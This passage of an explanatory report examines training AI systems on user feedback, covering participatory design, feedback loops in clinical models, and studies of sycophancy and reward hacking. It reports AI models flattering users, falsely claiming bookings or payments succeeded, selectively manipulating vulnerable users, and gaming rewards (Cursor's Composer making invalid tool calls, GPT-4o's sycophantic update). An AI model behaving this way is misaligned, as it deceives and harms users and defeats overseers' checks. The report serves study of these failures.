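| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Own, from success or failure only | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Own, from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Written by Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Own, from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
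| Claude Sonnet 5 | Written by Mistral Large | 31.4% | 46 |

Corrections raised Mistral Large's success rate by 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 5.7 to 15.7), while the verdict alone raised it by 3.9 points (0.8 to 7.2). Each correction was a complete, verified list of the right actions. A bank employee who had resolved the case could supply something similar, but a customer could usually supply only the verdict. On these numbers, the argument from knowledge is stronger for skilled operators than for ordinary users.

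The lessons also helped only when the same request came back. Late in the first round, the model could search lessons from most of the other requests, yet it did no better on new requests than the version with no lessons. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because the benchmark's requests mostly depend on separate policies, and they did not test new types of request. They ran each version only once, with feedback that was never wrong.

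They also didn't retrain either model on the same feedback, so the experiment cannot show that stored text works better than retraining, but it does show that corrections can improve a system without retraining. The argument from knowledge therefore has a gap in its final step, because the developer may not need to train on people's corrections even if they make the system better.

The lesson the refund assistant is missing can be written in one sentence: if an order has more than one parcel, check the delivery scan for each. The shop's staff could write that rule, test it on last month's claims and delete it if it caused problems, all without affecting other shops. They could also keep the rule after switching to another model, as the exchange of rules between Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 suggests, whereas a lesson trained into the old model's weights would not carry over.

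Some knowledge can't be put into words. Cursor's Tab model learned from hundreds of millions of requests when not to make a suggestion, and no programmer could have written down what it learned. How hard a robot should grip a paper cup is another example. Behdin and colleagues call it an open question whether a model can learn such things from text it reads while working. Stored rules can also become outdated. The instructions in Tablan and colleagues' experiment forbid the model to contradict a verified rule, with one narrow exception, so a model could keep following a rule from before the shop split its orders even though the facts behind it had changed. Their product has automatic routines for pruning old rules, but the bank's policies never changed during the experiment, so it didn't test whether those routines remove rules that a policy change has made outdated.

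### The argument from standing

A system's decisions can leave some people better off and others worse off. How to share out those gains and losses is partly a question of values, which engineering can't settle. The people who bear the results should therefore have a say, and taking part in training is one way to give them one. This argument doesn't require them to know more than the developer.

In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) trace such ideas to Scandinavian researchers of the 1970s and 1980s, who wanted workers to have more control over their jobs as new technology arrived. Large American companies took up participatory design in the same decades, but they did so because consulting office workers produced better products in less time and at lower cost. These companies accepted the argument from knowledge, but they could ignore the argument from standing because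 the products did not have to benefit the workers who had helped.

Lee and colleagues argue that engineering alone cannot settle these questions. No algorithm can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and someone has to decide how much efficiency to give up for fairness. The answer also varies between communities. Boston's schools considered software that would set starting times to reduce racial disparities, but its developers overlooked other things families cared about. Families objected, and the city never adopted it.

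One objection is that this argument would give people a vote on every algorithm that affects them, which few people want. Lee and colleagues partly agree. They think an organisation can reasonably design an algorithm by itself when everyone agrees on the measure of success, such as the shortest driving time. The argument is also stronger when people cannot leave. Someone claiming public benefits has no other office to go to, whereas a customer who dislikes a shop's refund assistant can buy elsewhere.

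A second difficulty is that helping to train AI systems may be the wrong way for people to influence them. People already influence powerful organisations through laws, courts and elections, and one concern Birhane and colleagues raise is that participation could become a substitute for democratic government and regulation. Supporters of participation have to reply that a law can forbid discrimination in food aid but can't settle whether a van should drive ten more minutes to reach a poorer district. Somebody will make that choice, and the people it affects could help make it.

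### A food charity's algorithm by vote

Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose the recipient for each donation, sometimes handling more than 100 donations a day. Under pressure they tended to pick recipients they had used recently, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more fairly without sending volunteers on much longer drives.

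Over a year, 23 staff, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations helped to build the system for allocating donated food. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, described by travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and similar factors, and chose which should get the food. The researchers used these answers to train a small model for each person, which weighted each factor and added up the results. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who finished, ten chose the trained model to represent them and five chose their own rules.

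One of the five chose rules that matched 76% of his answers over a trained model that matched 90%, because he thought policy should follow principles rather than individual cases. *WeBuildAI* also describes an employee who put poverty and income first in her handwritten rules but travel time first in her comparisons. She chose the trained model because she found it more realistic. The way a developer asks can therefore change what people appear to want, and people may not endorse a model that predicts their reactions well.

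When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients. The algorithm combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives m − k points to the option in place k out of m. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with 3 points, ahead of A with 2 and C with 1.

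Nearly all the participants wanted the charity's staff to have the most influence. Averaging their proposals gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Three employees took part, so each had about 15 votes out of 100. The system then showed a dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring recipients and how each group had ranked them, and the dispatcher made the final choice.

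Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It would have given about 20% of the donations to the half of the organisations that received the least, up from about 5% under the dispatchers. Donations would have gone to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the median trip would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

These results come from a simulation of an algorithm that the charity had not yet put into service, and the simulation included only some of the practical limits that dispatchers face. The researchers compared the algorithm with hurried people choosing from memory, but not with one they had designed for fairness on their own, so the gains might come more from automation than from the vote. Participants considered the process fair, which matters to the argument from standing even if an expert could have matched the result.

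Unlike ordinary preference tuning, the method keeps each person's model separate, so anyone can see how a group voted and where it lost. When a developer trains one shared model on millions of ratings, nobody can tell that a minority's view was outvoted. Separate models are also easy to update. Thirteen participants retrained theirs by answering another 50 to 100 questions. But the method used about eight factors that people could understand, and it is far from clear how to apply it to a chatbot.

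The people who eat the food had the strongest claim to a say, but they did not take part in this version. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons, and that they generally did not know how the donations worked. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white, and those who gave their income averaged $65,700 a year. The researchers intended to recruit more widely.

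The refund shop's customers, staff and managers could reasonably vote on how much proof a claim needs, since stricter rules stop fraud but also make it harder for honest people with missing parcels to get refunds. A vote cannot settle whether a particular parcel arrived, because that is a question of fact.

### Unpaid work and nominal consent

Even when people contribute, they may get neither payment nor influence in return. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, argue that users already do a great deal of work for machine-learning companies. They label photographs to prove they are human, put up with errors, and supply the clicks that improve the product, often without being paid, asked or acknowledged. Calling this participation makes it sound more generous than it is, which Sloane and colleagues call "participation-washing".

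Birhane and colleagues add that people can take part only if they know they are taking part. They also draw on Sherry Arnstein, whose "ladder" ranks forms of participation from extractive to empowering. Arnstein wrote that without a redistribution of power, participation is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Their historical example is colonial Africa in the 1920s, where Britain ruled through local chiefs and so claimed a legitimacy that the people under its rule had never granted. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design (2023)* finds that work labelled participatory AI has no shared set of principles.

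This objection weakens the argument from standing far more than the argument from knowledge. The model learns just as much from a correction whether or not the person who typed it agreed to help. But people who don't know about the training have no say in it, and people whose ratings the developer can freely discard have very little.

A company could reply that users are compensated by getting a better product, which they help to train. This is a fair answer when the improvement goes to the person who contributed, as with a personal copy. It is less convincing for a shared model, where people who contributed nothing benefit equally and the company keeps the revenue. The company might also say that one click is too small to pay for. Sloane and colleagues respond that this work is valuable to the systems' owners, so users should be able to agree or refuse, and should be offered compensation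 if they agree. They suggest telling people when their behaviour trains a model, offering an alternative to security checks that rely on labelling photographs, and not punishing those who decline to leave reviews.

Paying participants is practical when the group is small. Lee and colleagues offered theirs $10 an hour, partly because the sessions also produced research data. Paying hundreds of millions of users would be expensive, and it might attract people who click carelessly for money. Sloane and colleagues accept that lasting partnerships cost more as a product spreads, and they want companies to budget for them. They don't want less participation, and neither do Birhane and colleagues, who argue that it should keep growing, with more clarity about whom it serves.

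King and colleagues found that the major chatbot providers mostly obtain consent through a training setting that is on by default. Users can opt out, which is one of the things Sloane and colleagues ask for, but providers also count people who have never seen the setting as having agreed.

OpenAI instead has its business customers opt in, so asking first evidently works, but that leaves open who should be asked. If the refund shop opted in, it would be agreeing on behalf of the customers whose complaints are in its records, and most of them would never learn that their complaints had been used for training.

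## When honest feedback teaches the wrong lesson

Suppose every customer of the refund shop agreed to help train its assistant, wanted it to improve, and never lied. Training on their reactions could still make the assistant worse, even if it never learned to exploit their approval. People sometimes thank an assistant that has failed them, and they approve work they can't check. Most say nothing, and over time the records they leave reflect the assistant's own earlier decisions.

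### The arithmetic of approval

Imagine an assistant that trains only on conversations its users approved. They approve 90% of its successes and 40% of its failures, because some of them are polite and others haven't noticed that anything went wrong. If the assistant succeeds half the time, 100 conversations yield 45 approved successes and 20 approved failures, so failures make up 31% of its lessons. If it succeeds a tenth of the time, the same users approve 9 successes and 36 failures, and failures make up 80%. For a success rate s, with users approving a share a of successes and a share b of failures:

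share of failures among lessons = (1 − s)b / [sa + (1 − s)b]

The users behave identically in both cases, but the weaker assistant fails more often, so they have more failures to be polite about. Feedback is therefore least reliable when the system most needs correcting. The problem can also compound, because training on failures lowers s, which raises the share of failures in the next batch.

A good overall success rate can hide the problem. The refund assistant handles most claims well, but when customers with a missing second parcel reply politely, they are almost always approving a claim it handled badly.

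### A small model that trained every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, a preprint dated November 2026, Sirisilp Kongsilp tested how such errors build up. A small language model did 30 tasks a day for simulated users. After each task, a "judge" decided whether the attempt was good enough to learn from, and every night the model trained on the accepted attempts. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. Kongsilp ran this loop 127 times, each for up to a simulated year, and calls each run a life.

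Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online store that scores each purchase by how well it matches the shopper's request. The model, which had 0.6 billion parameters (weights), was regularly tested on 50 tasks it never trained on. Before any training it scored about 13 out of 100, mainly because it usually ran out of steps without buying anything.

The first experiment compared several judges. The simulated shoppers stayed silent a fifth of the time and otherwise gave a fixed reply that matched the outcome.

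| What decided which attempts became lessons | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgment | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgment, given the user's words | 23.1 |
| No training | 14.2 |

No deployed system has the true outcome for everything it does, so the top row is an upper limit. The lives in which the model judged itself averaged 55 on day 7, then fell by half over the next week. Giving the model the user's words didn't help. In a longer run, five lives of that kind peaked at 52 around day 6 and averaged 5 after a year, while a single life trained on true outcomes finished the year at 61.

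Kongsilp next used a separate frozen model as the judge, which was given only the user's request and reaction. The judge could also label a reaction unclear, and then the first model learned nothing from it. The simulated shoppers were also more lifelike. Some complained, some moved on without a word and some gave up politely. One shopper wanted loafers. The first model bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave that reaction its top score, with 92% confidence.

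Three of the five lives with this judge fell to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each had trained that night on one to three polite give-ups, and the model had almost stopped buying things. The other two lives reached 55 and 57 by day 14, close to the 62 that true outcomes produced.

So few mistakes could do so much damage because the first night's training had at most six lessons. Across 20 lives that used some version of the separate judge, seven trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Twelve of the other thirteen ended at 28 or higher, and the exception never learned anything.

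This comparison is stronger evidence than the study's most striking statistic because all the lives began at about the same level. That statistic is a rank correlation of −0.81, across 97 lives, between the share of failures among a life's lessons and its score on day 14. A correlation of −1 would mean that lives with a larger share of failures always scored lower. But as Kongsilp points out, a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from, so the low score partly causes the bad lessons. The correlation also weakens to −0.61 without the lives trained on true outcomes.

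A third version of the judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result and scored it only if it was, so thanks for the effort no longer counted. On recorded reactions, this version mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, while the fifth collapsed after training on a single give-up.

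The four survivors then declined. By day 60 they scored between 9 and 22, about as badly as lives in which the model judged itself, although at most a tenth of the survivors' lessons were failures. The cautious judge accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 in lives trained on true outcomes. This scarcity may explain the decline, but in an earlier experiment most lives kept their gains for two weeks on no more than seven lessons in total. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and proposes testing it by limiting a life trained on true outcomes to two lessons a day.

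This is one author's work, and every user in it is simulated. Kongsilp designed the shoppers' behaviour and built the third judge after seeing the second one fail. The third judge's labelling guide includes a near copy of that failure as a worked example, so it did better on those shoppers partly because it had been prepared for them. Most conditions had only three to five lives, and the models, at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. The main skill they learned in the shop was finishing a purchase, which may be unusually easy to lose. The collapses show one way learning from users can fail, but little about how often it would happen to a larger model with real customers.

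### Approval from people who cannot check

Even a judge that understands people perfectly can't learn from their feedback what they didn't know themselves. In Kongsilp's last experiment, the model handled customer service on a benchmark where success depends on a database that the customer never sees. Another language model played the customers. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights and sincerely thanked the model at the end, although it had not completed the task. The judge interpreted the thanks correctly and accepted the conversation as an example to learn from.

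Failures made up 80% of the conversations it accepted this way. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's exam score fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Scores also fell in runs trained on true outcomes, to 13%, so bad lessons weren't the only cause. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where runs trained on true outcomes ended at 35% and runs trained on customers' thanks averaged 2%.

The refund shop's customers are in a similar position. A customer who reads that a refund is on its way may give five stars, then discover a week later that the payment never went through, but the rating stays in the training data. The same customer can reliably say whether a parcel is on the doorstep, so the shop should decide how far to trust customers separately for each thing it asks them about.

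### Which reactions reach the training data

Unequal response rates distort the data even when every reaction is accurate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 customers are content and 1% of them leave a rating, while the other 100 are angry and 30% of them do. The developer receives 9 approvals and 30 complaints, so the angry tenth of customers supplies 77% of the ratings. Giving approvals more weight, as KTO allows, corrects the balance only if the developer knows how often each group responds, and it can't recover what people who never respond know.

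Users also sometimes praise a model for going along with requests it should have refused. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared requests that led to praise with random ones in two collections of chatbot conversations. The praised requests were slightly more toxic in both, and the researchers found such praise when they read examples. In LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models, the praised requests were also worse written than the random ones, and many were attempts to get around the model's safety rules. In WildChat, where people mostly wanted help with everyday tasks, the praised requests were better written. Rewarding praised answers would therefore teach a model different things depending on why people use it.

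Software that searches conversations for feedback also misses much of it. The same researchers hand-labelled every user message in 109 conversations. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Some accurate feedback is right only for the person who gave it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then explains that it should be vegan. They had a language model decide which complaints in real conversations should apply to everyone asking the same question, and it selected 47.9% of them. A person who checked a sample agreed with 86% of its decisions. If 47.9% is typical, about half of honest complaints would teach a shared model one user's tastes and should only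 be used to train that user's personal copy of the model.

### When advice changes the evidence

Accurately recorded outcomes can also mislead after people have acted on a system's advice. For example, a hospital model predicts that a patient is likely to die, doctors treat the patient more intensively, and the patient lives. The record shows dangerous test results followed by survival. A model retrained on these records learns that the results are safer than they are.

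Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), simulated this with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They trained a model to predict death and used it to flag patients in the next period. They then changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for some of the patients it had correctly flagged, and retrained it on the altered records. They set the model to catch 90% of deaths throughout, so any damage would show up as more false alarms. After one retraining, it lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, which is the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged.

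The study's preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives figures for the mildest case, in which only 5% of correct warnings saved a life. Specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so the model would raise false alarms for 73 of every 100 survivors instead of 56. The average fall over all the retrainings was smaller, from 0.60 to 0.48. The simulation also counted 1% of the patients the model correctly cleared as deaths, on the assumption that doctors would neglect them. Some of the loss may come from that assumption, although the preprint reports that retraining impairs the model even with little or no neglect.

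There is less evidence from real hospitals, but it supports the same conclusion. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used past records from King's College Hospital in London to test how well single measurements predict death within 24 hours. Age was a strong predictor, while haemoglobin did no better than chance. Low haemoglobin can signal a haemorrhage, which doctors can treat, and the researchers argue that successful treatment had erased the link between low haemoglobin and death from the records. They did not measure the treatments directly, which would have been hard to untangle. On their account, a model trained on these records would learn to find patients who will die regardless of treatment and overlook those whom doctors could save.

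Advice can also look right because people acted on it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers a blood-oxygenating machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get it, and they die. The retrained model then gives similar patients a zero chance. Retraining can reinforce the refund assistant's wrong refusals in the same way, because a case looks settled when the customer gives up.

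Retraining doesn't always do harm. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), a model predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit over six simulated years. Retraining it twice a year raised the chance that it ranked an admitted patient above one sent home, from 87.5% to 89.3%. Quarterly retraining did no better. The model's predictions don't seem to have affected who was admitted, so new records reflected changes in the world but not the model's influence. When a model does influence its data, *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) proves that the limits on its error depend directly on the share of people whose data change in response.

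### What new lessons erase

Even correct feedback can cause forgetting, in which new training makes a model lose old skills. The model uses the same weights for many skills, and training on one task changes them to fit that task's examples. If the training data includes no examples of an older task, performance on that task can fall.

In the customer-service lives that Kongsilp trained on true outcomes, the 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded most often with airline requests, so these supplied 72% of its lessons. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, though the exam was so short that this gain could be noise. Its score on telecom requests, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The telecom score fell in all six lives trained on true outcomes, across both model sizes.

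The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier training into each new batch. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites earlier findings that fresh or accumulated real data can also stabilise models that learn from data they have influenced. But replay preserves whatever is stored. Kongsilp's model already replayed its most recent lessons every night, which did not protect its telecom skills, and one collapsed life replayed its bad lessons for 60 days without recovering. A store balanced across different skills might do better, but Kongsilp did not test one.

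The refund shop would have to choose its old cases carefully. Replaying last year's claims about damaged goods could stop the assistant from forgetting how to handle them. But last year a single delivery scan proved that a whole order had arrived, and replaying cases that relied on such a scan unchanged would reteach the assistant the rule behind its wrong refusals.

### Choosing what to learn from

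Ignoring unclear reactions is the easiest protection. Suppose that, in the invented example, a stricter judge accepts 45% of successes and 5% of failures instead of 90% and 40%. When the assistant succeeds half the time, failures drop from 31% of its lessons to 10%. When it succeeds a tenth of the time, failures still make up half of its lessons, and 100 conversations yield only 9 lessons instead of 45. This approach therefore works best for a system that is already fairly good and has many users. A single shop's assistant might wait weeks for enough clear reactions to train on.

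Verified outcomes aren't distorted by users' politeness or ignorance, and in WebShop they were the only signal that held up for a year. They don't solve the hospital's problem, because the patient's survival is already a verified outcome. The developer there also needs to know when the advice changed the outcome. Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model a record of which patients had received care based on its predictions, and also tried dropping those patients from the data. Neither method fully restored the model's performance, and they concluded that no updating method seems to work in every case.

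*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) considers a more demanding remedy, in which doctors treat some patients without seeing the model's score. These patients' records show what happens without the score's influence, but if the score is useful, the patients lose its benefit. The question has come up in Scotland, where family doctors could already see and act on one version of a score that predicts emergency admissions when developers built the next, according to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*.

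Expert review is harder to assess, because none of these experiments had experts check feedback before the model trained on it. Work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggests that if another model did the checking, it could throw away the corrections that the trained model most needs. They had language models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. In real conversations, including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. They then took the cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model to pick the better answer. It chose the corrected one 34% of the time for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small one's.

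Those figures have their own weakness, because human checkers agreed only slightly with the automated measure of whether a real complaint had been resolved. They agreed with it much more on answers where the researchers had planted errors, and complaints helped there too. The study revised individual answers and did not train a model on the results.

Human experts would add most where they can see more than the user did. If a customer leaves satisfied but the refund never goes through, an employee who reads only the conversation will miss the problem too. The refund shop could have staff check a random sample of claims each week against the warehouse and payment records, including refusals that nobody disputed. Even 50 claims would include some from customers who never wrote back and whose missing parcels would not have shown up in any rating.

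## When the system learns to win approval

The customer who gave five stars for a refund that never went through made an honest mistake, and one such rating does little harm. But repeated training on such ratings can teach the assistant to mislead customers. Suppose it occasionally writes that the money is on its way when the payment has failed. Customers who get this message give higher ratings than those who learn of the failure, so each round of training makes the false message more common. Eventually the assistant sends it almost every time a payment fails, even though nobody intended to teach it to.

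### Why any route to approval will do

The calculation that turns ratings into new weights doesn't account for why a person liked an answer, so a thumbs-up makes a false answer more likely just as it does a true one. A model can learn to win approval this way without intending to deceive anyone. Its answers vary from one attempt to the next, and training makes the approved ones more common, including those approved for bad reasons. Engineers call it reward hacking when a system raises its reward without doing what its designers wanted the reward to measure.

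When the reward is human approval, the mildest result is sycophancy, telling people what they like to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. If the refund assistant tells a furious customer that his anger is justified, as it tells every furious customer, he can see that it is flattering him, though he may enjoy it. A false message about a payment is worse because it hides a failure the customer can't check. Worse still, the assistant could manipulate the people who are easiest to sway. It might hint to anxious, apologetic customers that they have misremembered their order, and they might drop a valid claim and thank the assistant. It would not do this to other customers, so staff who read a few ordinary conversations would probably miss it.

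### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal helps determine what the model learns. In this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

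OpenAI hasn't published the signals' weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the users' signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If the scores stay the same but the primary signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

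OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so its account can't establish how much of the damage the ratings caused.

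The new version did well in nearly every check before release. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the company judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the model had just trained on at least one of these, the thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to win thumbs-ups by flattery would therefore have passed.

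Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI chose to go with users' positive reactions over its testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

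The company finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, monitoring that included user feedback had clearly shown a problem. Late that night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when A/B results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These promises reduce the influence of users' ratings on what it releases, but OpenAI did not promise to stop training on those ratings.

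### Ratings at the end of a chat

Meta found a similar bias before building its training around it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained smaller models to predict whether a user would give an answer a thumbs-up, and could in principle have used those predictions as the reward.

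The predictions depended on when people rate. Users often ignored an early clarifying question and rated the concrete answer that came later, so the predictor scored long answers higher than questions. Users also tended to rate at the end of a chat, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common. The predictor therefore gave higher scores to flattery, a result Nie and colleagues compare to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. They concluded that such predictors were too easy to exploit for direct use in reinforcement learning. Meta uses them only as additional scores when it ranks candidate answers to pick training examples.

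Meta's main reward model, trained on the preferences of paid annotators, could also be misleading. For version 12, the reward model for user traffic scored the new answers above the old ones 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a figure above 65% as a warning that training has exploited weaknesses in the reward model.

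However, Meta discovered the fault because people used the product less, whereas flattery might make them use it more. Nie and colleagues list emoji, preachiness and false refusals among their measures of response quality, but not sycophancy, so their steady gains in engagement don't show that they avoided it.

### A controlled demonstration

The GPT-4o case involved several changes at once, and no outsider could repeat it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect of approval in a simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, whose reactions served as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained it on these ratings with KTO, the method that needs only single rated answers, then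 repeated the process with the updated model.

They chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of booking |
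| Advice on a risky choice | A user who took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers, because the best-rewarded answers often went directly against the model's safety training, and KTO cannot search for such answers and can only reinforce what the model happens to produce.

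The booking result doesn't depend on unusual users, because nobody could see the tool's error message and anyone might have thanked the model for a ticket that did not exist. In the therapy setting, by contrast, many real people would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only some of the simulated users rewarded harmful support. The background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent.

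Even when only 2% of users were easily swayed, the model learned to encourage harmful acts in conversations with them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This policy won the most approval, because encouraging everyone would have displeased 98% of users and encouraging no one would have lost the approval of the other 2%. The effect persisted even when the descriptions no longer identified those users as gullible.

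A particular danger of training on users is that the model can learn to win their approval by exploiting their individual weaknesses. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in the conversations they rate. A paid annotator usually judges a conversation without being part of it, so the model has no information about that person and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Remedies that moved the problem

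Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did not help much, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. In the therapy setting, it made the model look safer on public tests, but the model did not behave much better with vulnerable users.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This reduced the harm in several cases, but none of the four filter versions worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the openly harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in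 such weather. The customer still had no ticket, but a reviewer would have found it harder to object to the conversation.

Ordinary safety tests were also poor at detecting the damage. Scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed. When only 2% of users were easily swayed, the trained model scored about the same as the original. This is expected, because the test questions don't come from people with the traits that trigger the behaviour.

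When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying to a therapy user, it almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being. A reviewer who trusted these explanations would have approved much of the behavior the researchers wanted to prevent.

### What simulated users cannot show

A simulation can show what training does with a given set of ratings, but not how often real people give such ratings. Some people probably do reward a chatbot for supporting a bad decision, but this experiment doesn't show whether they make up 2% of users or far fewer, or whether they would be as easy to identify in real conversations. Simulated users also don't return to complain when they discover that they have no ticket. Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in the risky-choice setting was unrealistic. They did not test real users, partly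 because it would have been unethical to expose people to some of these models.

They repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters and again found harmful behaviour. The result is therefore not peculiar to one small model, but the same team used the same simulated settings, so this is not an independent replication. They also cite a lower-stakes study with real people, in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on annotators' judgements could teach a model to mislead people about whether its answers were correct.

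Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This pattern fits their results, but companion apps may simply attract more lonely and dependent users than other products. Later accounts from OpenAI and Meta provide field evidence that approval can favour flattery. Neither company reports checking whether its model treated easily swayed people differently, so Williams and colleagues' most serious finding is still supported only by simulation.

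### Who can catch a cheating system

Composer, the coding agent that Cursor retrained every few hours on programmers' reactions, learned to exploit its reward at least twice. Cursor originally threw out training examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as the one for reading files, so an invalid call could never receive a negative reward. On tasks that Composer would probably fail, a real attempt earned a negative reward on average, so training led it to make invalid calls instead. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

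The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made to the code, so a response with no edit couldn't lose reward for a bad one. When an edit looked risky, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead. Programmers want an agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking too much never became a disadvantage. While monitoring Composer, Cursor noticed the change and revised the reward. Otherwise, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply.

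Jackson and colleagues nevertheless think that cheating is harder to sustain with real users. In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score, and nothing else reveals the cheating. Programmers have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempt at cheating becomes in effect a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it by definition improves the model. This is true, but reward hacking occurs precisely when the reward fails to capture what users want.

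Their own examples give the claim only modest support. Cursor's staff caught the needless questions through monitoring, and the post does not explain how the broken calls were discovered. Still, programming is a favourable case, because a programmer can see that the agent has asked a pointless question instead of changing the code, and can run the code to find out whether it works. The evidence from the GPT-4o episode is mixed. Users in the small test approved of the flattering model, but feedback after the full release helped to expose it within days.

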